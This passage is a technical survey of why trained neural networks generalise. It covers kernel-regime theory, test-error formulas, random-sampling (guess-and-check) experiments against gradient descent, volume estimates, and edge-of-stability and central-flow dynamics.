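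Even under these assumptions, gradient descent does not reach the least-norm solution exactly. For a single unit, Lai and colleagues prove that the distance between the solution it reaches and the least-norm solution is of order √(n₋/V), where n₋ is the number of examples with negative labels and V is the total variance of the inputs. This distance shrinks as the dimension grows, but so does the length of the least-norm solution. With labels of size 1 and n₊ positive examples, that length is close to √(n₊/V), so the distance remains a roughly constant proportion of the solutions' size.

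### Very wide networks

There is one setting in which the least-norm theorem does apply to deep non-linear networks. For small changes to its parameters, any smooth network behaves almost like a linear model:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(θ₀, x)

Here θ₀ is the starting point and ∇f(θ₀, x) lists how sensitive the output for x is to each parameter. These sensitivities play the role of the input's coordinates. If the approximation holds throughout training, gradient descent on squared error reaches the interpolating solution with the smallest change in the parameters. The predictions then depend on the data only through the kernel

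K(x, x′) = ∇f(θ₀, x) · ∇f(θ₀, x′)

which measures how much a small step that changes the output for x also changes the output for x′.

In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler named this function the neural tangent kernel and showed that the approximation becomes exact for infinitely wide networks with a suitable scaling. If a network adds up the outputs of m units and divides by √m, the units each need to move only a distance of order 1/√m to change the result by a fixed amount. In a very wide network, the units therefore stay close to where they started, so the sensitivities barely change.

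Width alone does not keep the kernel fixed during training. If the network divides by m instead of √m, each unit has to move by a distance that does not shrink with width, and the kernel changes. Woodworth and colleagues build on work by Lénaïc Chizat and others, who showed that a network of any width approaches the kernel regime if its initial scale is large enough. In the difference-of-squares model, for example, the initial kernel is 8α² times the ordinary product x·x′, so kernel theory predicts the solution (0.4, 0.8). This is correct for α = 10, where u₂ moves only from 10 to 10.02. For α = 0.01, the prediction is wrong, because u₂ grows about a hundredfold and the kernel changes completely.

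### Formulas for the test error

When the kernel stays fixed, theorists can often predict the test error itself. A kernel and a source of inputs together determine a list of patterns, which are functions of the input that are uncorrelated with one another. Pattern i has a strength λᵢ, and kernel regression is linear regression on coordinates with these strengths as their variances. Let cᵢ be the amount of pattern i in the true rule, with each pattern scaled to an average square of 1, and let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels. For n examples and an exact fit, first find the number κ for which the shares

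Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

add up to n. The average squared error on new data is then approximately

( Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² cᵢ² + σ² ) / ( 1 − (1/n) Σ Lᵢ² )

Lᵢ is the proportion of pattern i that the model learns. Each example provides one unit of learning, and stronger patterns receive more of it. The denominator accounts for the error added by fitting noise and by mistaking unlearned patterns for learned ones. In 2020, Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan used methods from statistical physics to derive formulas of this kind. Their predicted curves closely matched the measured error of kernel regression on image data such as MNIST.

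In the simplest case, all d patterns have the same strength. Each share is then n/d, and the formula becomes

S · (1 − n/d) + σ² / (1 − n/d)

where S is the sum of the cᵢ². The exact equations of Varma and Hassibi for linear regression with Gaussian inputs give the same result when the numbers of examples and weights grow in proportion. With d = 1,000, S = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the predicted error is 1.01 for 100 examples and 0.70 for 500, but 1.10 for 900. The last figure is no better than always predicting zero. As n approaches d, the model has barely enough freedom to fit the noise and does so with very large weights. More data can therefore raise the test error, which a bound that falls steadily with n cannot reproduce.

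The formula also shows when fitting noise does almost no harm. Suppose there are 10 strong patterns with λ = 1 and a million weak ones with λ = 0.00001, and the true rule uses only the strong ones. With 1,000 noisy examples, the model learns 99% of each strong pattern and the denominator is 0.989, so fitting every noisy label exactly raises the test error by about 1.1% of the noise variance. The model fits the noise using the weak patterns, which act like the junk coordinates in Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro's example. On a new input, they add an error whose standard deviation is about 3% of the original noise's, since √(1,000/1,000,000) ≈ 0.03.

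This is the benign overfitting that Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler analysed in 2019 for the least-norm solution. The extra error from fitting noise is, up to constants,

σ² · ( k/n + n/R )

where k is the number of strong directions in the inputs and R is the effective number of weak ones, which equals the square of their total variance divided by the sum of their squared variances. They proved both an upper and a lower limit of this form. In the example, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.001. Overfitting is benign only if there are far fewer strong directions than examples and far more weak ones. The rule to be learned must also lie mainly in the strong directions, because the model learns almost nothing about the weak ones.

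These results provide the connection that the philosophers say is missing, because they show which data make the least-norm solution a good one. They are also much more accurate than bounds, but the formula for the test error requires knowing the strength of every pattern and how much it contributes to the true rule. Researchers usually estimate these from a large labelled sample, which they could also use to measure the test error, so the formula gives no independent guarantee. It is useful because it predicts a whole learning curve and identifies which properties of the data determine the curve's shape.

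### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

The patterns and their strengths depend on the architecture, the starting point and the inputs, but not on the labels. A network in the kernel regime therefore cannot use the labels to learn which input features matter and give them more weight. The wide-network limit leaves out this process, which is called feature learning.

When only 10 of 10,000 equally varying coordinates matter and there are 100 examples, the kernel spreads its 100 units of learning evenly over all the coordinates, so it learns only 1% of each relevant weight. The difference-of-squares model with a very small initialization can represent no more functions than the kernel model, but it concentrates its learning on the coordinates that help to fit the labels. The large steps in Taheri and colleagues' theorem on the product of two coordinates have a similar benefit.

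Woodworth and colleagues argue that this richer regime is the relevant one for explaining deep learning's success. They found a similar transition between the two regimes in experiments on matrix factorisation and deep ReLU networks. Their theorem suggests that many real networks lie between the two limits, because reaching the rich limit can require an extremely small initialisation. The function Q describes this intermediate range exactly for the difference-of-squares model, but no comparable formula exists for deep ReLU networks.

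## Experiments that replace gradient descent with random sampling

To measure how much gradient descent contributes in an ordinary network, researchers can replace it with a procedure called guess and check. They draw all the weights at random, keep the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise draw again. This samples interpolating solutions in proportion to the share of parameter space they occupy. If the sampled networks do as well on new data as trained ones, gradient descent is not the main reason that trained networks generalise. If they do worse, the difference shows what gradient descent adds.

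The volume hypothesis predicts that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data will generalise about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. It holds that most parameter settings that fit the data, measured by volume, also generalise well, so almost any method of finding a fit would find a good one. Wilson's argument about volume is a version of this hypothesis.

Testing the hypothesis directly takes a lot of computation. A function that answers yes or no at random fits n labels with probability 2^(−n), so it takes about 65,000 draws to fit 16 examples, 4 billion to fit 32 and 10^15 to fit 50. Random networks can fit real labels more or less often than this, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially.

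### From random weights to functions

Drawing weights at random makes some functions more likely than others, because a larger share of the possible weight settings computes them. For example, a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to the four possible inputs. The chances of some of these 16 functions, when w₁, w₂ and b are uniform between −1 and 1, are as follows.

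| When the unit answers yes | Chance per draw |
|---|---|
| Always | 27.1% |
| Never | 27.1% |
| When the first input is 1 | 4.2% |
| When at least one input is 1 | 4.2% |
| When both inputs are 1 | 2.1% |
| When exactly one input is 1 | 0% |

Suppose the training data contain two examples, with the answer no for (0, 0) and yes for (1, 1). Four functions fit these examples, and about one in seven random draws of the weights gives one of them. Guess and check returns "both inputs are 1" with probability 1/7 and each of the other three with probability 2/7, because it keeps the functions that fit in their original proportions. In Bayesian terms, the random weights define a prior over functions, and guess and check draws from the posterior.

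Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued in 2019 that deep networks have a strong bias of this kind towards simple functions. As Pakman and colleagues summarise the work, the probability of a function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the length of its description. The exponential rate matters because about 2^K functions have a description of K bits. If each one's probability fell more slowly than 2^(−K), the complicated functions would together be more probable than the simple ones.

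In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard, Louis and two others moved networks towards a "chaotic" regime, in which similar inputs tend to give unrelated outputs. This weakened the networks' preference for simple functions and made them generalise worse. Damien Teney and others found in 2024 that each architecture, when given random weights, mostly computes functions of a particular complexity, which is often but not always low.

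None of this involves training. Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Joar Skalse and Louis made the link to training in a 2021 paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. They argued that stochastic gradient descent reaches different functions about as often as Bayesian sampling would, so the inductive bias comes mainly from the prior. Pakman and colleagues caution that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, and does not carry over directly to practical networks.

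They also think simplicity bias is a better basis for an explanation than volume. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the true rule as well as the network, so saying that good solutions take up most of the volume may only restate what needs explaining. The distribution of functions that random weights produce does not depend on the true rule, and it favours good solutions only when random weights produce the true rule fairly often.

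### Guess and check on small image tasks

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran guess and check with LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, on two-class versions of the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used training sets of 2 to 32 examples and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network could fit the training examples perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images, but guess and check rarely found such solutions. Its test accuracy was much better than a linear model's and, Chiang and colleagues report, comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent.

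Because larger weights can lower the loss without changing any prediction, Chiang and colleagues divided out the size of the weights in each layer. They then compared guessed and trained networks only if their normalised losses fell within the same narrow range. They acknowledge in their slides that stochastic gradient descent would do much better without this step, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

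One of the main ways gradient descent might improve generalisation is by finding networks with unusually low normalised loss. Comparing networks at equal normalised loss removes that advantage. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the volume hypothesis, namely that networks with the same normalised loss generalise about equally well however they are found.

For larger training sets and ten classes, they replaced guessing with other searches that don't use gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and a greedy random search tries small changes around the best network so far. The networks found by both methods generalised about as well as those trained with stochastic gradient descent. As their slides note, these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that moves in small steps from a starting point can have an implicit bias of its own,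 so the networks it finds are not a fair sample of the solutions.

### The effect of the starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the comparison had also put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Weights between −1 and 1 are far larger than the usual starting weights and produce very large outputs. As soon as the network gets the training examples right, its loss and gradients are close to zero. Training then practically stops, leaving some examples only just on the correct side of the decision boundary.

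Guess and check does not have this problem, because rescaling a layer of these networks never changes which class they predict. Peleg and Hein used stochastic gradient descent to train 2,000 LeNets from larger starting weights and 2,000 from standard ones, on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected as many networks by guess and check. With the larger starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, gradient descent rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

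In another test, Peleg and Hein used guessed networks as starting points for training. These networks already fitted every example, but gradient descent improved their test accuracy in almost every case, and the resulting networks were as good as those trained from an ordinary start. So most of the space that fits these 16 images contains networks clearly worse than the ones training finds. This contradicts the strong form of the volume hypothesis on this task.

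The guessed networks were still far more accurate than chance, which would give 50%. Fitting the 16 examples with random weights accounts for about 33 of the 46 points by which trained networks beat chance. Gradient descent adds the remaining 13.5 points, cutting the error from about 17% to under 4%, so neither the architecture nor the optimiser alone explains the trained networks' accuracy.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network, using LeNet and two other architectures. Wider networks did better after training, but guessed networks of different widths performed about equally well. Random weights also fitted the data equally often at every width. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from gradient descent, which finds larger margins in wider networks. Extra depth made guessed networks worse and left trained networks the same or worse. They attribute this effect of depth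 to the architecture.

Chiang and colleagues reported that randomly sampled networks improve with width. Peleg and Hein attribute their disagreement with this result to how the loss is normalised. At a given normalised loss, wider networks do better under the original normalisation but worse under one based on how steeply the output changes with the input. Peleg and Hein therefore rely on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

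These results cover only two-class tasks, with at most 32 training examples. Peleg and Hein suspect that depth would help guessed networks with more data, but guessing required too much compute for them to check.

### Measuring volume without guessing

Methods from statistical physics can estimate the volume of solutions that random guessing would almost never find. Physicists use them to count the arrangements of a material that have a given energy. Here, the same methods estimate the volume of parameter space with a given training loss or accuracy and a given test accuracy. The entropy is the logarithm of this volume.

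*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied such a method to a small fully connected network that separates points on a spiral. Among networks that fitted the training set, those with the highest entropy had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth.

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to several tasks, with training sets of 40 to 2,500 examples. At a low training loss, the volume typically peaked at a test performance as good as or better than that of carefully tuned stochastic gradient descent. The paper calls this the high-entropy advantage. It was stronger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough. This limits what the finding implies about the much wider networks that people use in practice.

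Random solutions did worse than trained ones in Peleg and Hein's experiments but often did better in those of Yang and colleagues. Peleg and Hein had used tiny training sets, while Yang and colleagues had mostly used larger ones. Pakman and colleagues noticed this difference and tested whether gradient descent loses its advantage as the training set grows.

### A random walk through binary networks

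Pakman and colleagues used networks in which every weight is either −1 or +1. Their base model has 75,958 weights, which allows about 10^22,866 different networks. A deeper model adds a second convolutional layer, and a wider one doubles the number of hidden units. Each learned to recognise ten classes from MNIST or FashionMNIST, using 30, 300 or 600 training images.

Let g(A, Q) be the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The goal is to find the value of Q at which g is highest among networks that fit every training image. A random solution would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to this peak. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which Fugao Wang and David Landau published in 2001, estimates g by a random walk:

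1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q), and set a correction factor f to about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the accuracies (A′, Q′) of the resulting network.
3. Move to this network with probability g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise, stay at the current network.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the pair where the walk now stands by f, and add one to the count of visits to that pair.
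5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root, reset the counts and continue.

An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time among the most common kinds of network. The rule in step 3 corrects for this. If the estimates imply that the proposed pair contains 20 times as many networks as the current one, the walk accepts the move with probability 1/20. Each visit to a pair raises its estimate, which makes the walk less likely to return. The estimates settle when the rule offsets the differences in how common the pairs are, so that the walk visits them all about equally often. Reducing f in stages then refines the estimates.

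The researchers flipped three to nine weights at a time, which gave an acceptance rate of about 40%. They stopped after f had fallen to about 1.000008. To save time, they considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracies in a band about ten percentage points wide around the peak. They divided this region among several walks that occasionally exchanged networks. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours, with almost a billion steps per walk.

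For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a method that updates ordinary weights but computes the network's outputs with binary ones. They used Adam for the updates, on either the full training set or small batches. The table gives test accuracy at the peak for random solutions, then the average for full-batch training.

| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
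|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| FashionMNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| FashionMNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| FashionMNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

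In every row, the advantage of gradient-based training is smaller with 600 examples than with 30. For the base model on MNIST, it falls from 30.2 points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the data grow.

But with 600 examples, full-batch training is still between 5.4 and 13.5 points ahead, and small-batch training between 6.7 and 11.7. The decline is also uneven, since the gap widened between 300 and 600 examples in four of the 12 comparisons. The largest increase, from 8.3 points to 12.6, was for the deeper network on MNIST with full-batch training. The other three were about one point or less, which is small compared with the variation between training runs.

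Part of the decline occurs because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which leaves less room for a difference in percentage points as both methods improve. With more data, the ratio of random solutions' errors to those of full-batch training rose for all three networks on MNIST but fell for all three on FashionMNIST. For the base model on MNIST, it rose from 1.7 with 30 examples to 2.2 with 600. Whether gradient descent matters less with more data therefore depends on the dataset and on how one measures its contribution.

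The peak also narrowed as the training set grew. This makes a random solution's test accuracy more predictable, but it also makes solutions a few points above the peak rarer. Gradient descent can therefore come closer to the typical accuracy while still finding very unusual solutions.

The amount of data cannot fully explain the earlier conflict. Yang and colleagues found random solutions that matched or beat trained ones, whereas trained networks did better in every comparison in this experiment, even though the two studies used training sets of overlapping sizes. The tasks and networks also differ, and binary weights may change the result. Pakman and colleagues say they did not aim to model large-scale training directly.

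### Bounds for random solutions

Theory can show when guess and check should work. Suppose a single random draw of the weights computes the correct rule with probability p. The correct rule always passes the check, so guess and check will usually stop within a few times 1/p draws. The draws don't depend on the training data, so the finite-class argument applies to the list of draws, with about 1/p functions in place of |H|. The returned network's error is then at most about ln(1/p)/n. If p is 10^(−100), about 23,000 training examples are enough for an error below 1%.

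*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to prove a version of the volume hypothesis. If n is large enough compared with ln(1/p), then with high probability over the training data, networks with an error above a chosen level take up only a small fraction of the volume that fits the data. The amount of data this guarantee requires for a large network therefore depends on how small p is.

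They show that p can be much larger than the number of weights suggests if a narrow "teacher" network can compute the correct rule. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, with every weight equal to −1, 0 or 1. It has 785,000 weights, so a particular setting has a probability of 3^(−785,000). But if a network with ten hidden units computes the rule, ten units of the larger network can copy it. The other 990 need only an outgoing weight of zero, so their incoming weights can take any value. This fixes only 8,840 weights, and the number of examples needed for a 10% error falls from about 8.6 million to about 97,000.

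So the bound depends mainly on the complexity of the rule, not on the size of the network that learns it. It still requires a narrow teacher that agrees with the labels, and such a teacher may not exist for photographs or text.

A related bound needs no teacher. If P is the probability that random weights fit all n training labels, the PAC-Bayes inequality limits the average error of the networks that guess and check returns:

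−ln(1 − average error) ≤ ( ln(1/P) + ln(n/δ) ) / (n − 1)

This is essentially the bound by Valle-Pérez and Louis that matched measured errors well. If random weights fit two-class labels no more often than coin tosses do, P is 2^(−n) and the bound is just above 50%, no better than guessing. It is lower only if the architecture already favours functions that fit the real labels.

Both bounds concern random solutions, so using them to explain trained networks also requires assuming that gradient descent selects solutions in a similar way, or at least selects ones that are no worse. Trained networks were more accurate than random ones in the experiments of Peleg and Hein and of Pakman and colleagues. An upper limit on the error of random solutions may therefore also hold for trained networks on these tasks, but it can't explain why training does better.

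### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Matrix completion allows a cleaner comparison, since theorists can analyse both methods. Guess and check draws the factor matrices at random until their product matches the known entries. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that guess and check generalises worse as the factors get wider. They say matrix completion is the first standard model in which guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent. They also proved that guess and check generalises better as the number of factors increases, and their experiments were consistent with this.

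Width has this effect because each entry of the product is a sum over the hidden dimension. When the sum has many terms, the entries behave like independent random numbers, so the known entries carry almost no information about the missing ones. Selecting factors that fit the known entries therefore does not make the missing entries more accurate.

Depth has the opposite effect because multiplying many random matrices drives their product's singular values apart. For 2 by 2 matrices with independent Gaussian entries, in the long run each additional factor doubles the typical ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller. Ten more factors increase the ratio about a thousandfold, so most products of many such matrices are close to rank 1. With enough factors, random sampling can produce the low-rank preference that theorists observed in gradient descent.

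The effects of width and depth on random solutions vary widely between the studies.

| Study | Task | Greater width | Greater depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Two-class images, up to 32 examples | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten-class images, binary weights | Usually better | Mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |
| The 2022 entropy study | Points on a spiral | – | Better |

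The effect of the architecture therefore varies. Random weights favour different functions depending on how the layers combine, and whether this helps depends on the task.

### Changing the optimiser or its start

Other experiments still train the network but change one part of the training. They can use networks of realistic size, but they test only the part that changes. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image classifier with 11 methods that use gradients and two that don't. The results differed somewhat between methods, but all were far better at generalising than a linear model. Huang and colleagues take this as strong evidence that most of the regularising effect comes from the shape of the loss rather than from the choice of optimiser.

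Random batches do not seem to be necessary either. Jonas Geiping and others showed in 2022 that full-batch gradient descent with explicit regularisation can match stochastic gradient descent. This shows that the regularisation can replace the noise of random batches, not that the noise has no effect. The experiment also still uses gradient descent, so it does not test the volume hypothesis.

Other changes to training do affect generalisation. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with a quasi-Newton method, which also uses the curvature of the loss and doesn't use random batches. The quasi-Newton method reached deeper minima when it ran for long enough, but these generalised less well. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all methods that fit the data generalise equally well.

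The starting point can matter even more. In 2020, Shengchao Liu, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Dimitris Achlioptas trained image classifiers first on random labels and then on the true ones. Without explicit regularisation, stochastic gradient descent fitted the true labels, but the resulting networks generalised poorly. With regularisation, the bad start did not hurt generalisation in the end. The optimiser, architecture and final training data were the same as in an ordinary run, so stochastic gradient descent does not reliably avoid bad solutions by itself. Its success depends partly on the small random weights it normally starts from.

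If training sampled solutions in proportion to their volume, a bad start should not affect the results. This experiment is therefore evidence against treating stochastic gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler in all conditions. The two could still give similar results from an ordinary start, where the largest regions of good solutions may also be the easiest to reach.

In grokking, where a network generalises long after it fits its training data, gradient descent does worse than random sampling, at least for a time. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares the delay to glass, a liquid that cooled too fast for its molecules to reach an ordered arrangement. On this account, the optimiser lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck at a solution that memorises, although the solutions that generalise occupy more volume. Zhang, Shang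 and colleagues built an experimental optimiser on the Wang–Landau method, and it learned to generalise without the delay. It found solutions with large weights, so small weights are not necessary for generalisation on this task.

### Estimating volume around a large network

Guess and check is infeasible for language models, but researchers can instead train a model and estimate how much of the parameter space around it behaves the same way. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) did this for Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters. They estimated the probability that weights drawn at random from the model's initialisation distribution would land in the region around the trained weights where the KL divergence from the trained model's predictions is at most 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits).

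The method resembles the volume measurements of Fan and colleagues, but it limits the change in predictions rather than in training loss. With 31 million dimensions, the largest distances dominate the result even more. Doubling the distance in one direction multiplies that direction's contribution to the volume by 2^31,000,000, or about 10^9,300,000. A few directions that random sampling almost never finds can therefore account for nearly all of the volume. Scherlis and Belrose found that earlier methods underestimated volumes by millions of orders of magnitude. Using information from the optimiser to choose better directions reduced but did not eliminate the error.

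They also found that regions of networks that generalise badly were smaller than regions of networks that generalise well. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, but the hypothesis concerns the total volume of each kind of region, and they compared individual regions. If bad regions vastly outnumbered good ones, the bad regions could still take up most of the space.

In Fan and colleagues' MNIST comparison, the networks trained on only 60 digits lay in larger regions than the more accurate ones. They argue that the volume hypothesis can explain this, because training on a small dataset leads to the networks that take up the most volume among those that fit it, and with so few examples those networks are mediocre. If so, large volume makes a solution easy to find but doesn't guarantee that it is good.

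## Measurements and theories of training as it happens

Researchers can also train an ordinary network, record its weights and loss during training, and look for equations that predict those measurements. This approach includes gradient descent, which random sampling leaves out, and the whole network, most of which the exactly solvable models leave out. However, the equations lack the guarantee that a bound provides. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) accept this in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* because they value accurate predictions of the average case above rigorous bounds on the worst case. So far the most precise predictions concern full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training examples.

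### The edge of stability

For a loss with one weight, ½sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and s is the curvature, the gradient is sx. A gradient descent step of size η therefore multiplies x by 1 − ηs. With a step size of 0.01 and a starting distance of 1, x is (1 − 0.01s)^t after t steps.

| Curvature s | Factor per step | Distance after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
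| 150 | −0.5 | almost 0 |
| 200 | −1 | 1 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 117 |

A negative factor means that each step crosses the minimum. Above a curvature of 2/η, here 200, every step lands farther from the minimum than the last. With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent on a bowl-shaped quadratic loss is stable only if the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, is below 2/η. Many theorems assume that the sharpness stays within this limit during training. The convex stability bound of Hardt and colleagues, for instance, requires a step size of at most 2/β, where β is an upper limit on the curvature.

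In real networks, the sharpness rises to the limit and stays there. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With a step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training, which they call progressive sharpening, but never reached the limit of 600. With a step size of 0.01, it reached the limit of 200 partway through. The weights then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, by more each time, and after about 215 steps the training loss spiked. Training would have diverged on a quadratic loss, but here the loss came down again and kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. They named this regime the edge of stability.

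Two further experiments show that the step size sets the plateau. Cutting the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run made the sharpness start rising again immediately, and it stopped near 300. The other experiment added momentum, which changes the limit. On a quadratic loss, the limit with standard momentum is (2 + 2β)/η, where β is now the share of each step that carries over into the next. For β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, this is 380, compared with about 136 for a variant called Nesterov momentum. In each run with momentum, the sharpness rose to the limit for that algorithm and levelled off.

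Training can avoid the edge of stability, but it takes longer. In one comparison, training the network took 3,700 steps with a step size small enough to stay below the limit, and 1,000 with a larger one. When Cohen and colleagues approximated infinitely small steps to train VGG, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying stable throughout such a run would require a step size below 0.0009.

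The rule has exceptions. Sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and it disappears in the infinitely wide networks that kernel theory describes. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, sharpness typically drops at the end of training because the loss flattens as margins grow. With small random batches, sharpness does not settle at a particular value, although larger steps and smaller batches both lower it. Cohen and colleagues did not know why progressive sharpening occurs, and they did not claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation.

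### How the swings lower the sharpness

A loss with two weights is enough to show why training survives. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, studies an example that simplifies to

L(x, y) = ½yx² − εy

where ε is a small positive number. This is a valley with its floor along x = 0. The curvature across the valley is y, and the floor slopes gently down towards larger y, so training drifts into ever narrower parts. One step of gradient descent gives

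x → (1 − ηy)x and y → y + ηε − ½ηx²

With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the limit on y is about 6.67. While x is tiny, y rises by 0.003 per step. Once y passes 6.67, x flips sign at every step and grows. When x is more than about 0.14 from the floor, ½ηx² exceeds ηε and y starts to fall. Once y is below 6.67, the swings in x shrink, y begins to rise again, and the cycle repeats. Berthier's full example has two more terms, which make the cycles die down and prevent the weights from balancing on the valley floor beyond the limit.

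Alex Damian and others showed in 2023 that the same mechanism operates for losses in general. Suppose the weights are displaced by x along the sharpest direction u from a central point w. The gradient there is

∇L(w) + x·S(w)·u + ½x²·∇S(w) + smaller terms

where S is the sharpness. The second term produces the swings. The third means that every step also moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the sharpness, and the push grows with the square of the displacement. Optimisation theory usually stops at the second term and so misses it.

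### Central flows

Following every swing is hopeless once several eigenvalues have reached the limit, because the swings interact and often become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, predict the average path instead. Averaged over time, x is zero but x² is not. The second term in the gradient therefore vanishes and the third survives. Writing σ² for the average of x², the smoothed path follows

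dw/dt = −η [ ∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w) ]

It remains to find σ². Along this path, the sharpness changes at the rate

η(−∇L · ∇S) − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

The first part is progressive sharpening and the second is the effect of the swings. Since measured sharpness stays near 2/η, the two must cancel, which gives

σ² = 2(−∇L · ∇S) / ‖∇S‖²

In the two-weight valley this is 2ε, or 0.02, the value of x² at which y stops rising. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a matrix replaces σ², and Cohen and colleagues determine it by requiring that no eigenvalue rises past 2/η. When every eigenvalue is below the limit, the correction is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow.

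Under this equation, the smoothed path stays in the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. It follows gradient flow inside that region and slides along the boundary when it gets there. A larger step size η therefore moves the weights faster and also shrinks the region they can enter.

The theory also predicts the training curve. The average loss during training is the loss on the smoothed path plus σ²/η, the extra loss from bouncing between the valley walls. In the two-weight example, this extra loss is about 0.067. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss on the smoothed path never rises, even while the recorded loss jumps up and down.

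They tested the equations on six architectures. A convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer learned to classify a subset of CIFAR-10, while a transformer and two other sequence models learned to sort. In each test they ran gradient descent and the central flow from the same starting weights. The two generally stayed close, much closer than gradient descent stayed to gradient flow. The network's predictions and the smoothed loss curve generally matched too. In a run of the vision transformer with a step size of 0.01, the first eigenvalue reached the limit around step 2,900 and the second around step 3,600. The equations accurately predicted the size of the swings in each unstable direction, although the swings looked erratic.

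In the stable phase of training, gradient descent stays far closer to gradient flow than any worst-case analysis guarantees. Existing bounds on the distance between the two grow exponentially with training time. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody has explained why gradient descent and gradient flow stay so close.

The match gets worse at larger step sizes, with cross-entropy rather than squared error, and after very large spikes in the loss. It can fail for networks with ReLU units or other components that have kinks, and many of the networks in the bounds literature are of this kind. Calculating the flow also takes a lot of compute, so the tests used small networks and datasets. Cohen and colleagues expect the same behaviour at larger scales, because other researchers have observed the edge of stability at those scales.

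Two omissions matter more for claims about ordinary training. First, the equations cover gradient descent and some adaptive methods, including RMSProp (Adam without momentum), but not momentum or random batches. Cohen and colleagues aren't sure that stochastic gradient descent follows any smooth path that such an equation could describe. Second, they set generalisation aside, since the best test accuracy usually requires small batches. Their theory treats the loss as a black box, and it gives the strength of the pressure on sharpness but not how that pressure affects what the network learns.

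The original derivation of the central flow is informal. Berthier obtains the flow as a limit, by letting the valley become steep compared with the slope of its floor. With a steepness ratio of 10,000, the weights swing at every step, the cycles of rising and falling sharpness take on the order of 100 steps, and movement along the floor on the order of 10,000. He calls his results "conjectures with strong supporting evidence", because his method matches terms without bounding the error. He also has to assume that the limiting path stays within the stable region, and he can build artificial examples in which it doesn't.

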